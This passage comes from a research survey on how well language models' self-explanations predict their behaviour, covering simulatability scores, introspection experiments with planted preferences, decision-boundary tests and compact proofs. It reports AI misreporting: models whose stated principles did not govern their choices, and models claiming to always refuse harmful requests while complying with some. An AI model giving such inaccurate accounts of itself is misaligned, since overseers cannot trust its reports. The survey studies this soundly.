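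The region where an explanation applies can also depend on unstated conditions. Limpijankit and colleagues imagine a model advising someone who gets chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and exercise less hard. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The advice changes even though every symptom in the original explanation is still present. The explanation applied only if nothing else relevant was going on, and a complete list of everything relevant would be very long.

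Readers fill these gaps in different ways. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model could again compare lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

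Annotators still disagreed when asked what an explanation logically entails, although the question was meant to reduce such disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.50 for StrategyQA and only 0.27 for the preference data. Chen and colleagues also let annotators use common sense. If a model's explanation includes the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators should predict that the model will answer "yes" for pigs, because pigs are omnivores. A model that hadn't learned that pigs are omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting itself, but its explanation would still lose precision.

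The instructions for language-model observers had to settle similar questions by example. In one, the statement that the Netherlands borders the North Sea is enough to predict that the model will say Amsterdam is near the North Sea. In another, the statement that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar isn't enough to predict its answer about palm trees. Both choices are reasonable, but a stricter observer might not make the first prediction, and a looser one might make the second.

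Where a self-explanation falls on the tradeoff between precision and breadth therefore depends partly on how readers interpret it. A reader who takes "all birds can fly" to be about eagles and similar birds will rarely be wrong, but can't use it to make predictions about penguins. Taking it literally allows a prediction for every bird, but some of those predictions will be wrong.

People can easily infer too much from an explanation. In the study with human users, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. According to the researchers, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led the participant to abandon a correct prediction.

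A careful reader may also be unable to tell which changes to an input matter. *Would this change your answer?* reports that the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. It made this mistake in 26 out of 30 responses, but in only one out of 30 after researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The new names did not change what the code did, so a reader would have had little reason to expect them to affect the model's answers unless the explanation mentioned the names.

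## How far a self-explanation reaches from the answer it explains

Like a LIME explanation, a language model's explanation of a single answer doesn't specify how much another input can differ before the reasons stop applying. Mayne and colleagues tested how well explanations from 18 models apply to inputs close to the original, and for one model they also tested inputs further away. They adapted Chen and colleagues' test by taking the related questions from real datasets, which made it possible to count the features that differ between two inputs.

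### Counting the errors an explanation removes

Each question describes a case, such as a patient with chest pain, and asks for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then reads a similar case and predicts what the first model will answer. It does this once knowing only the original case and answer, and once knowing the explanation as well.

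Let $A_0$ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0} = 1 - \frac{1 - A_1}{1 - A_0}$$

The NSG is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it leaves the number of errors unchanged, and negative if it adds more errors than it removes. For Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, predictors were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them. The error rate fell from 28.82% to 18.56%, so the NSG is 10.26 / 28.82, or about 35.6%.

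Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors. The last column below gives the share of cases in which all five were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model explaining itself | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
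| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not clearly do better.

NSG differs from fidelity. With explanations, predictors were equally accurate about Qwen 3 32B and Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus has a lower NSG because its answers were easier to guess without explanations. The score also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained only about five percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. All five were language models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, human accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which would be an NSG of about 5%, although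 the questions and the model were different.

### Which inputs count as nearby

Six of the seven datasets are tables with between 8 and 13 features. They cover diabetes, heart disease, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing, and whether employees will leave their jobs. Mayne and colleagues sorted numerical features into ranges and paired each input with others that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. It has no fixed list of features, so they paired scenarios that involved the same kinds of people in different numbers. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

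They chose this range because changing one feature at a time can't reveal how features interact, while a distant question may test what the model knows instead of how it decides. In an earlier example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Using real records also avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

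A range of two features is very narrow. A table with 11 features and four possible values for each would have about 4.2 million combinations, and only 529 would differ from a given input in at most two features. Real data are concentrated in the common combinations, so the share of actual people covered would be larger. Even so, an explanation could pass this test and still be useless for most inputs.

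The sample also leaves out unusual cases, probably including people with rare combinations of features. Mayne and colleagues kept an input only if it had enough neighbours and those neighbours had a reasonably even mix of correct answers. The results therefore describe explanations in crowded parts of the data where the correct answer varies.

Even within this range, the benefit varied greatly between subjects. NSG averaged 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where it was negative for several models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, meaning predictors made 30% more errors after reading the explanations. Two models also scored only 9.4% and 2.9% on a set of written questions about social stereotypes.

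Open-ended prompts may be harder still. The lack of benefit reported in *Would this change your answer?* held for two Qwen models (8 billion and 397 billion parameters) and for five observers ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, so neither a small model nor a weak observer seems to account for it.

### Moving further from the explained input

Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for Qwen 3 32B to see how quickly explanations become less useful as inputs differ more. They left out the moral dilemmas, used four of the five predictors, and drew 500 pairs from each of the six tables, with each pair differing in at most one, three or five features. NSG fell steadily as the number of differing features grew.

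The researchers had expected explanations to help less at greater distances, since a local explanation should be most informative near the input it was written for. The number of combinations covered also grows very quickly with distance. In the imaginary table with 11 features, 34 combinations differ from a given input in at most one feature, 4,984 in at most three, and 143,980 in at most five. Explanations still helped predictors when the maximum distance was larger, so their usefulness declined gradually instead of ending at a particular distance.

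Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted a new surrogate each time they widened the circle around an input, so their results show how well an explanation can do when it is made for a region of that size. In this experiment, the model wrote its explanation without being told which other inputs it would have to cover. If someone had asked Qwen 3 32B to describe how it judges patients who differ in up to five ways, it might have written something more useful for distant cases and less useful for close ones. The experiment therefore shows how far from the original input an ordinary self-explanation still applies, but not the best balance a self-explanation could achieve between close and distant cases.

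A lower NSG also doesn't have to mean that predictions based on the explanation became less accurate. Some invented numbers show why:

| Tested inputs | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 70% | 80% | 33% |
| Far, first possibility | 70% | 75% | 17% |
| Far, second possibility | 80% | 84% | 20% |

In the first case, the explanation is a worse guide to distant inputs. In the second, predictions with the explanation are more accurate than before, but NSG falls because predictors already do well without it. Interpreting the decline requires knowing accuracy both with and without the explanation at each distance.

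Accuracy without explanations is likely to change with distance. The model's answer for one patient is strong evidence of its answer for another who differs in one feature, but weaker evidence if they differ in five. The predictor then has to rely more on its own judgment of the new patient, which could make prediction harder, or easier if the new patient is a clear case.

Explanations also reduced false predictions of change. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor, compared with 12% to 20% with an explanation. An explanation that lists several reasons can give a predictor grounds to expect the same answer for a patient with one different feature, because most of the reasons still apply. It gives weaker grounds when five features differ. Explanations may therefore help at short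 distances partly by making predictors less likely to predict a change, which takes much less information than describing where the model's answer does change.

The number of changed features is a crude measure of distance. In the loan example, suppose the model rejects a 22-year-old who earns 50 thousand and explains that applicants need an income of at least 60 thousand. For a 30-year-old with the same income, the explanation gives the wrong prediction. If the 30-year-old's income is instead picked at random, the explanation is right about 80% of the time, even though more features have changed. A steady fall in accuracy with distance is therefore a finding about these datasets, and other models or tasks could show a different pattern.

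In the real data as well, how reliable an explanation is depends on which feature changes. For breast cancer recurrence, all five predictors were 1.83 times as likely to be wrong when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A difference in the tumour's degree of malignancy had no such effect, although it changed the models' answers most.

The distance experiment also tested a single model, and only on yes-or-no questions about short lists of features. Qwen 3 32B was one of the four predictors, so in some cases a model was predicting its own behaviour. The sampling may also have affected the result, because an input qualified only if it had enough neighbours within the maximum distance. Inputs with many neighbours one feature away are probably more typical than inputs whose neighbours are five features away, and typical inputs may be easier to explain. The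 result fits other researchers' findings on local surrogates, but it is too limited to give a general rate at which self-explanations lose their value.

### A general principle that failed nearby

Some explanations fail on inputs they clearly seem to cover. In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will hit a barrier and kill four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that swerving would deliberately direct the car into pedestrians and that keeping to the current path is generally better when braking is impossible.

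Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill the four women and swerving would kill the four men. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although all five predictors had expected it to continue straight. In a summary of the research, Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that the explanation never mentions gender.

Taken literally, the principle about swerving applies to a wide range of dilemmas, whoever is involved. It failed in a scenario where the number of deaths, the victims' occupations and the car's options were the same as in the original, so distance from the original doesn't explain the failure. The principle resembles a rule with high coverage and poor precision, like "aged 25 or over, so denied" for the loan model. The word "generally" allows exceptions but doesn't help a reader predict this one.

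The example is good evidence that GPT-5.2's stated principle did not govern its choices, but weaker evidence about what did. Both answers fit a preference for protecting women, but they also fit a model that rates the options almost equally and picks one more or less at random. Each model answered each question only once. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also switched, which makes chance less likely, but the researchers chose this case as an illustration from thousands of pairs. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 stated that its choice was arbitrary, and a single answer to each question can't show whether that was true.

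*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) identifies randomness as a general problem for tests of self-explanations, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by collecting repeated answers from two models. A predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations reached only about 35% for each model, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

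For the ten models where Mayne and colleagues report the figure, all five predictors were wrong in about 6% to 15% of cases. They call the explanations in these cases "highly misleading", but some of the cases may simply have been hard, since the count can include ones the predictors also got wrong without the explanation. The predictors' errors were clearly not independent. For Qwen 3 32B, predictors with explanations were wrong 18.6% of the time on average, and about 40% of those errors came from cases where all five were wrong. Having several observers read the same explanation would therefore often fail to catch the problem.

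In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her job as an executive. It reversed its prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but both changed at once, so the test can't show which one mattered. Such cases don't seem to reflect a general tendency to hide the use of sensitive features. In the income data, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not.

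A model's stated confidence may give readers some indication of how useful its explanation is. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence in its answer, its explanation improved predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for medium confidence and 2.9 for low. The difference between high and medium confidence was similar in the other commercial models but inconsistent in small open models.

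### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help a predictor by identifying what matters about a patient, even if it contains no information about the particular model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from a different family. They compared the three strongest models from each of five families.

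| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand. Borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what predictors learned was not specific to the model.

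The remaining advantage can matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary and junior position given her age and education. For a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's. Both explanations fit the original employee, but they implied that the prediction would hold for different sets of employees.

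Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to self-knowledge. Most of the models could draw on reasoning they had written before answering, but the Gemma models had no such reasoning and still showed a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models may be able to observe something of their own decision process, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

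Hong and Roth found a similar split in a test where one model's chains of thought also helped an observer predict other models' answers. For each of their three models, chains of thought from the other two provided 87% to 94% of the benefit of the model's own. Two quite different tests therefore suggest that around a tenth of the benefit is specific to the model.

### Length and format

Longer explanations were not more useful. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for the user, which averaged 135 words, consistently had a higher NSG than the reasoning the models had produced before answering, which averaged 722. Raising the size limit on a rule list can't lower the best achievable fidelity, but a predictor reading a long text has to find the relevant parts. The models were also told to discuss in their explanations how each piece of information had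 influenced the decision and to list the most important factors, which they didn't have to do in their reasoning.

Hong and Roth compared several formats of more similar length. Besides the models' own explanations, they used a method that hides parts of a passage to find which sentences or words most affect the answer. They put the results into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had another language model rewrite them more fluently. The table shows how much each format increased the share of the observer's predictions that exactly matched the model's answers, averaged over three models.

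| Format | Average length in words | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 33 | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 37 | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 46 | 8.6 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 23 | 3.5 |
| Fluent rewrite | 31 | 2.1 |
| Most influential word | 10 | −0.3 |

Adding the most influential word to the sentence made the explanation longer and less helpful. The fluent rewrite used the same evidence but lost most of the benefit. Chains of thought did best. They were only about 33 words long, much closer to an ordinary explanation than to 722 words of reasoning, so this does not necessarily contradict the result for Qwen 3.

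The large gain from quoting a sentence is probably weak evidence of how the models decide. The instructions that Hong and Roth print for the observer don't include the passage, so a quoted sentence may supply the answer to the next question. For Llama 3, even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential one. In a second test, Hong and Roth gave a small model the passage and trained it to imitate each model's answers, with or without that model's explanations as extra training material. Influential sentences made almost no difference in this test. Chains of thought still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama 3 and 3.3 for Mistral, so their benefit can't come only from revealing parts of the passage.

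Earlier research had found that no format was reliable across models and tasks. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested three kinds of self-explanation that can be checked against the model's own behaviour. In the first, the model edits the input so that its answer should change. For example, Llama 2 rejected a job candidate with a biology degree, then edited the résumé to say computer science instead. It accepted the candidate when the researchers showed it the edited résumé in a new conversation, so they counted the explanation as faithful. In the second kind, the model lists the words it needs to answer, and in the third, it blanks them out. Both count as faithful if the model can no longer answer without those words.

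For film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and blanked-out text for Falcon 40B. The best format also changed with the task. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only for film reviews, while its lists of words were faithful for two of the other three tasks but not for film reviews.

Each check uses only one altered input, so it tests an explanation over the smallest possible region. The successful edit to the résumé shows that Llama 2 would accept that candidate with a computer science degree, but not that it would accept anyone else with one. A model could also pass trivially by blanking out the whole text, although Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen.

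Later work found similar limits. *Mind the Gap*, which tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, found that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgements, but the reasoning they suggested still differed from the models' actual reasoning. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at finding edits that changed their answers. Prompts that guided the models with rationales led to edits that were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but that changed the models' answers less often. A smaller edit shows more precisely where a model's answer changes, and these models were less accurate when they tried to give that precision.

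## Language models describing their general decision rules

An explanation of a single answer leaves readers to guess how far it applies. Researchers can instead ask a model how it makes a whole type of decision. The model's description is meant to hold for every decision of that type, so researchers mainly need to measure how often it is right. They usually cannot check this directly because they do not know what rule the model follows. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the check possible by choosing the rules themselves and training models to follow them.

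### Planting a rule

Plunkett and colleagues made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and each character prefers the option with the higher score

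$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is its value, rescaled so that all attributes have the same range. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights.

The researchers estimated the weights the models had adopted by fitting a logistic regression to 50 new choices for each character. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they weighted each attribute.

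Under this design, the models couldn't guess their weights from common sense, because a random rule is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations.

### How well the reports matched

The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. "Ordinary preferences" are those the models already had about 100 new characters, for whom nobody had planted weights.

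| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and weights planted | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, reported and used | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As a check, the researchers also collected reports from the original models, which had not been trained on the planted preferences. These reports had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models used, so the fine-tuned models' reports weren't just guesses about what people tend to like.

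A correlation isn't a fidelity, but we can convert one into the other roughly. Suppose a reader predicts each choice from the reported weights, the options differ at random, and the model follows its own weights exactly. If the weights average about zero, the reader's predictions are right with probability

$$1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. This gives about 67% or 68% for the first reports and 77% after training, compared with 50% for guessing. Five numbers therefore cover every choice of a given type, but the reader would still get almost a quarter of them wrong.

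Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the planted weights, not the slightly different ones the models had adopted, for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. A model that learned to report the planted weights perfectly would therefore score only 0.84 or 0.87, which makes the models' scores of 0.74 and 0.75 more impressive. The highest correlation found in a similar test of people is about 0.80.

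The gain also carried over to ordinary preferences, which is the most important result for using such reports in practice. But the new decisions had the same format as the old ones, with two options, five attributes and a request for five numbers. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training helps models describe anything other than such choices.

### Following a rule without being able to report it

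A model can follow a planted rule well and still describe it badly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes. All of them learned to choose correctly, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models were negatively correlated with the weights they used to choose. The researchers have no explanation for this.

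They then trained a tuned version of the largest model and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, the weights it used correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. The model's choices alone would have shown little difference between these two stages.

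Whether a model can describe a rule seems to depend on where it stores the rule. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in the 32-billion-parameter model the preferences moved to earlier layers as the reports improved. The 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words.

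An accurate report also doesn't prove that a model has examined how it decides. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might separately teach a model that Macbeth likes low ceilings, and the model could report this fact without drawing on whatever drives its choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider the original experiment's controls strong but point out that it doesn't rule out this possibility, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. A stored fact is just as useful for predicting choices while it remains true, but further training could change the choices without changing the fact.

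Atkinson and colleagues provide some evidence that models don't store the information they use for choosing entirely separately from the information they use for reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models that had learned the same preferences. In each pair, one model reported its preferences accurately and the other didn't. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. But the groups overlapped, so this measure can't establish whether a particular model reports accurately.

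### Training models to describe their own workings

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got their correct answers by experimenting on models instead of planting rules. They trained models on three tasks:

- **Describing features.** A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The explainer has to say what kind of text the feature responds to, such as city names.
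- **Predicting interventions.** The researchers replace some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the model's answer changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the model would answer without the hint.

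Li and colleagues tested whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves by training both a copy of the model being explained and a different model. To score descriptions of features, a language model rated how closely each one matched a reference description on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of predictions that were exactly right.

| Task | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Itself, untrained |
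|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Interventions | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Interventions | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Hints | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hints | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training mattered far more than the choice of explainer. Before training, Qwen3 8B predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, but its answer changed for about two thirds of the test questions.

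Models explained themselves better than another model did in every comparison, but the other model still reached 70% to 92% of their scores. The advantage also doesn't strictly depend on a model explaining itself, since Llama 3 8B, a close relative with very similar activations, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did (77.0). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how well the researchers had first matched its activations to the smaller model's.

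On the intervention task, Qwen3 8B was right 59.9% of the time even when the researchers trained and tested it without showing it the inserted activation, which is better than Llama's 54.1% with the activation. Much of what Qwen learned therefore seems to be how it tends to answer such questions, rather than how to read its own activations.

The skill transferred only to similar tasks. After training on features, Llama 3.1 8B could also describe complete activations, which combine many features. The researchers scored these descriptions by using them to predict how strongly the activation would match each word of a text. The predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the real values, compared with 0.43 for Llama without this training. For descriptions of the difference between two activations, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.21. Li and colleagues trained separately for each of the three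 tasks, so it is unclear from their results whether learning one helps with another. *Would this change your answer?* likewise describes the transfer in earlier work on self-explanation as narrow, for example from one hint format to another.

Li and colleagues present the hint task as describing "decision rules", but each prediction concerns one edit to one question. An explainer that gets 83% of these predictions right has learned something general about when Qwen follows hints, though it hasn't produced a rule that a person could read and apply to the next question.

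### Asking where a decision would change

Researchers can also test what models know about their decisions by asking them for an input that would have changed the outcome. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to seven models on three simple tasks. The models judged whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each input had two or four features, so the researchers could collect each model's answer for every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. This showed them exactly where each model's answers changed, without their planting a decision rule in it first.

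They asked for two properties. A proposed change is valid if the model really does give the other answer when it sees the edited input in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have worked. For an input $x$ and a valid edit $x'$, they measured the overshoot as

$$d(x, x') - \min_{z:\, f(z) \ne f(x)} d(x, z)$$

where $f$ is the model and $d$ is the average difference between two inputs across all features, as a share of each feature's range.

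For example, the loan model rejects a 22-year-old who earns 50 thousand. If only income can change, the minimal valid answer is "an income of 60". "An income of 100" is also valid but overshoots the minimum by 40% of the range, and "an income of 52" is invalid.

The researchers first asked for any change that would alter the decision, then for the smallest such change. The table averages their results over the seven models. The overshoot figures include only valid changes, while the last column is a share of all inputs.

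| Task | Request | Valid | Average overshoot | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 13% | 9% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 2% | 18% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 3% | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 2% | 14% |

When any change that altered their decision was acceptable, the models made large ones. Asked to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This answer is almost certain to be valid, but anyone could give it without knowing anything about o3. It shows only that the boundary lies somewhere between the original house and the largest one. Telling the rejected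 loan applicant that "an income of 100" would be enough is just as safe and unhelpful. In ExSum's terms, such claims have low sharpness.

When asked for the smallest change that would flip their prediction, which requires a precise answer, the models gave valid answers only 28% of the time on average. If they had just been imprecise about where their decision boundary lay, they should have overshot it about as often as they fell short, and roughly half of their answers would have been valid. The lower figure suggests that they also had a bias towards changing too little. A patient who lowered their blood pressure by the suggested amount might find that the model still predicted heart disease.

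This tradeoff has a different cause from the one for rules and surrogates. A short rule may be unable to avoid mistakes because no rule that short fits the model. Here, every input has a smallest valid change, which takes no more words to state than a large one. Safe answers and precise answers conflicted only because the models lacked information about where their decision boundaries were.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Rewording the requests or changing the measure of distance made little difference. Inconsistent answers weren't the main problem either. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid changes stayed invalid under every wording. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input in 30 samples of its reasoning about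 house prices. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

All seven models are now old, and none was specially trained to describe itself. However, the more capable ones did not do clearly better than the rest.

These results are compatible with the moderately accurate reports about condos and refrigerators. Weights describe which attributes matter and in which direction, while a boundary is an exact point. A model could correctly report that income counts for much more than age and still be unable to state that the threshold is 60 thousand. The planted rules had no threshold, because each decision was a choice between two options.

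### From planted rules to ordinary behaviour

A planted rule is short by design. Five weights describe Macbeth's preferences completely, so a short and faithful description exists before anyone asks the model for one. For ordinary behaviour, there may be no such description. Let $F(r)$ be the fidelity of the rule a model states, and $F(g)$ the fidelity of the best rule $g$ of the same length. The shortfall then has two parts:

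$$1 - F(r) = \big[1 - F(g)\big] + \big[F(g) - F(r)\big]$$

The error in a model's stated rule has two parts. The first is the error that no rule of that length could avoid, and the second comes from the model's failure to find the best such rule. In experiments with planted rules, the first part is small as long as the model has learned its rule well, so a poor report comes from the second. In ordinary behaviour, a poor report could come from either. Good results on planted rules are evidence only that the second part can be small.

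The results for ordinary preferences are the most direct evidence that the skill carries over, but the "weights used" in that experiment came from a regression, which is a global surrogate with five coefficients. The reported correlations don't show how well that regression predicted the models' choices. Suppose a model prefers large condos in quiet areas and small ones in noisy areas. The regression could give floor area a weight near zero, and a model that reported zero would be scored as accurate, even though floor area affects almost every choice it makes.

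Common sense is also harder to rule out here as the source of accurate reports. A model's ordinary preferences probably resemble most people's, so it could report them fairly well by describing what people usually like. Atkinson and colleagues suspect this is why most of their models gave better reports than chance before any fine-tuning, and it could explain the initial correlations of 0.46 and 0.40. The later improvement might partly come from learning how to use the scale, for instance by showing that noise matters with a negative weight instead of a high positive one. Having a different model predict the same weights would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

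In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their policies for 45 categories of harmful request, such as whether they always refuse or make exceptions, and compared these policies with the models' responses to actual requests. Nobody had planted or fitted these policies. The average consistency was 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4.1 and 0.80 for o4-mini. Most violations occurred when a model claimed to refuse every request in a category but complied with some.

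"I always refuse" is about as short and broad as a rule can be, so these failures look like the usual inaccuracy of simple rules that cover everything. But the scores are a rough measure of self-knowledge. All of the violations came from clearly harmful requests, where refusal was the expected response whichever type of policy a model had stated. A model could therefore score well just by refusing often, and o4-mini refused far more of these requests than the others.

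o4-mini also gave no testable rule for 29% of the categories, which Mittal left out of its score. Its 0.80 is therefore the fidelity of a set of rules that covers only 71% of the categories. If no short rule describes how a model handles some kind of request, declining to state one would be more accurate than making one up. At least some of o4-mini's missing rules had a simpler cause, though, because it refused to discuss its policy at all.

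## Descriptions and proofs about a network's internal parts

Most of the explanations discussed so far describe which outputs a model gives for which inputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its weights and activations. An accurate account of the mechanism should also hold for untested inputs, so it might be both faithful and broadly applicable. The clearest tests of this idea use networks small enough for researchers to prove things about them.

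### From understanding to proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head, a component that sets how much each number in the list contributes to the output. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible lists.

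The networks all worked in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the list 10, 50, 30, 20, 50 gets nearly all the weight. If the list contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 still gets about 77%.

To turn this understanding into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a number $C(f)$ from the weights of a network $f$. They also prove mathematically that for any weights, and a random list $x$,

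$$C(f) \le P(f(x) = \max(x))$$

Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The bound is still valid if the understanding behind it is mistaken, though it may be low.

The right-hand side is both the network's accuracy and the fidelity of a five-word explanation that covers every input, "it outputs the largest number". The proof therefore guarantees a minimum fidelity for a very short global explanation.

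### Brute force against a shorter proof

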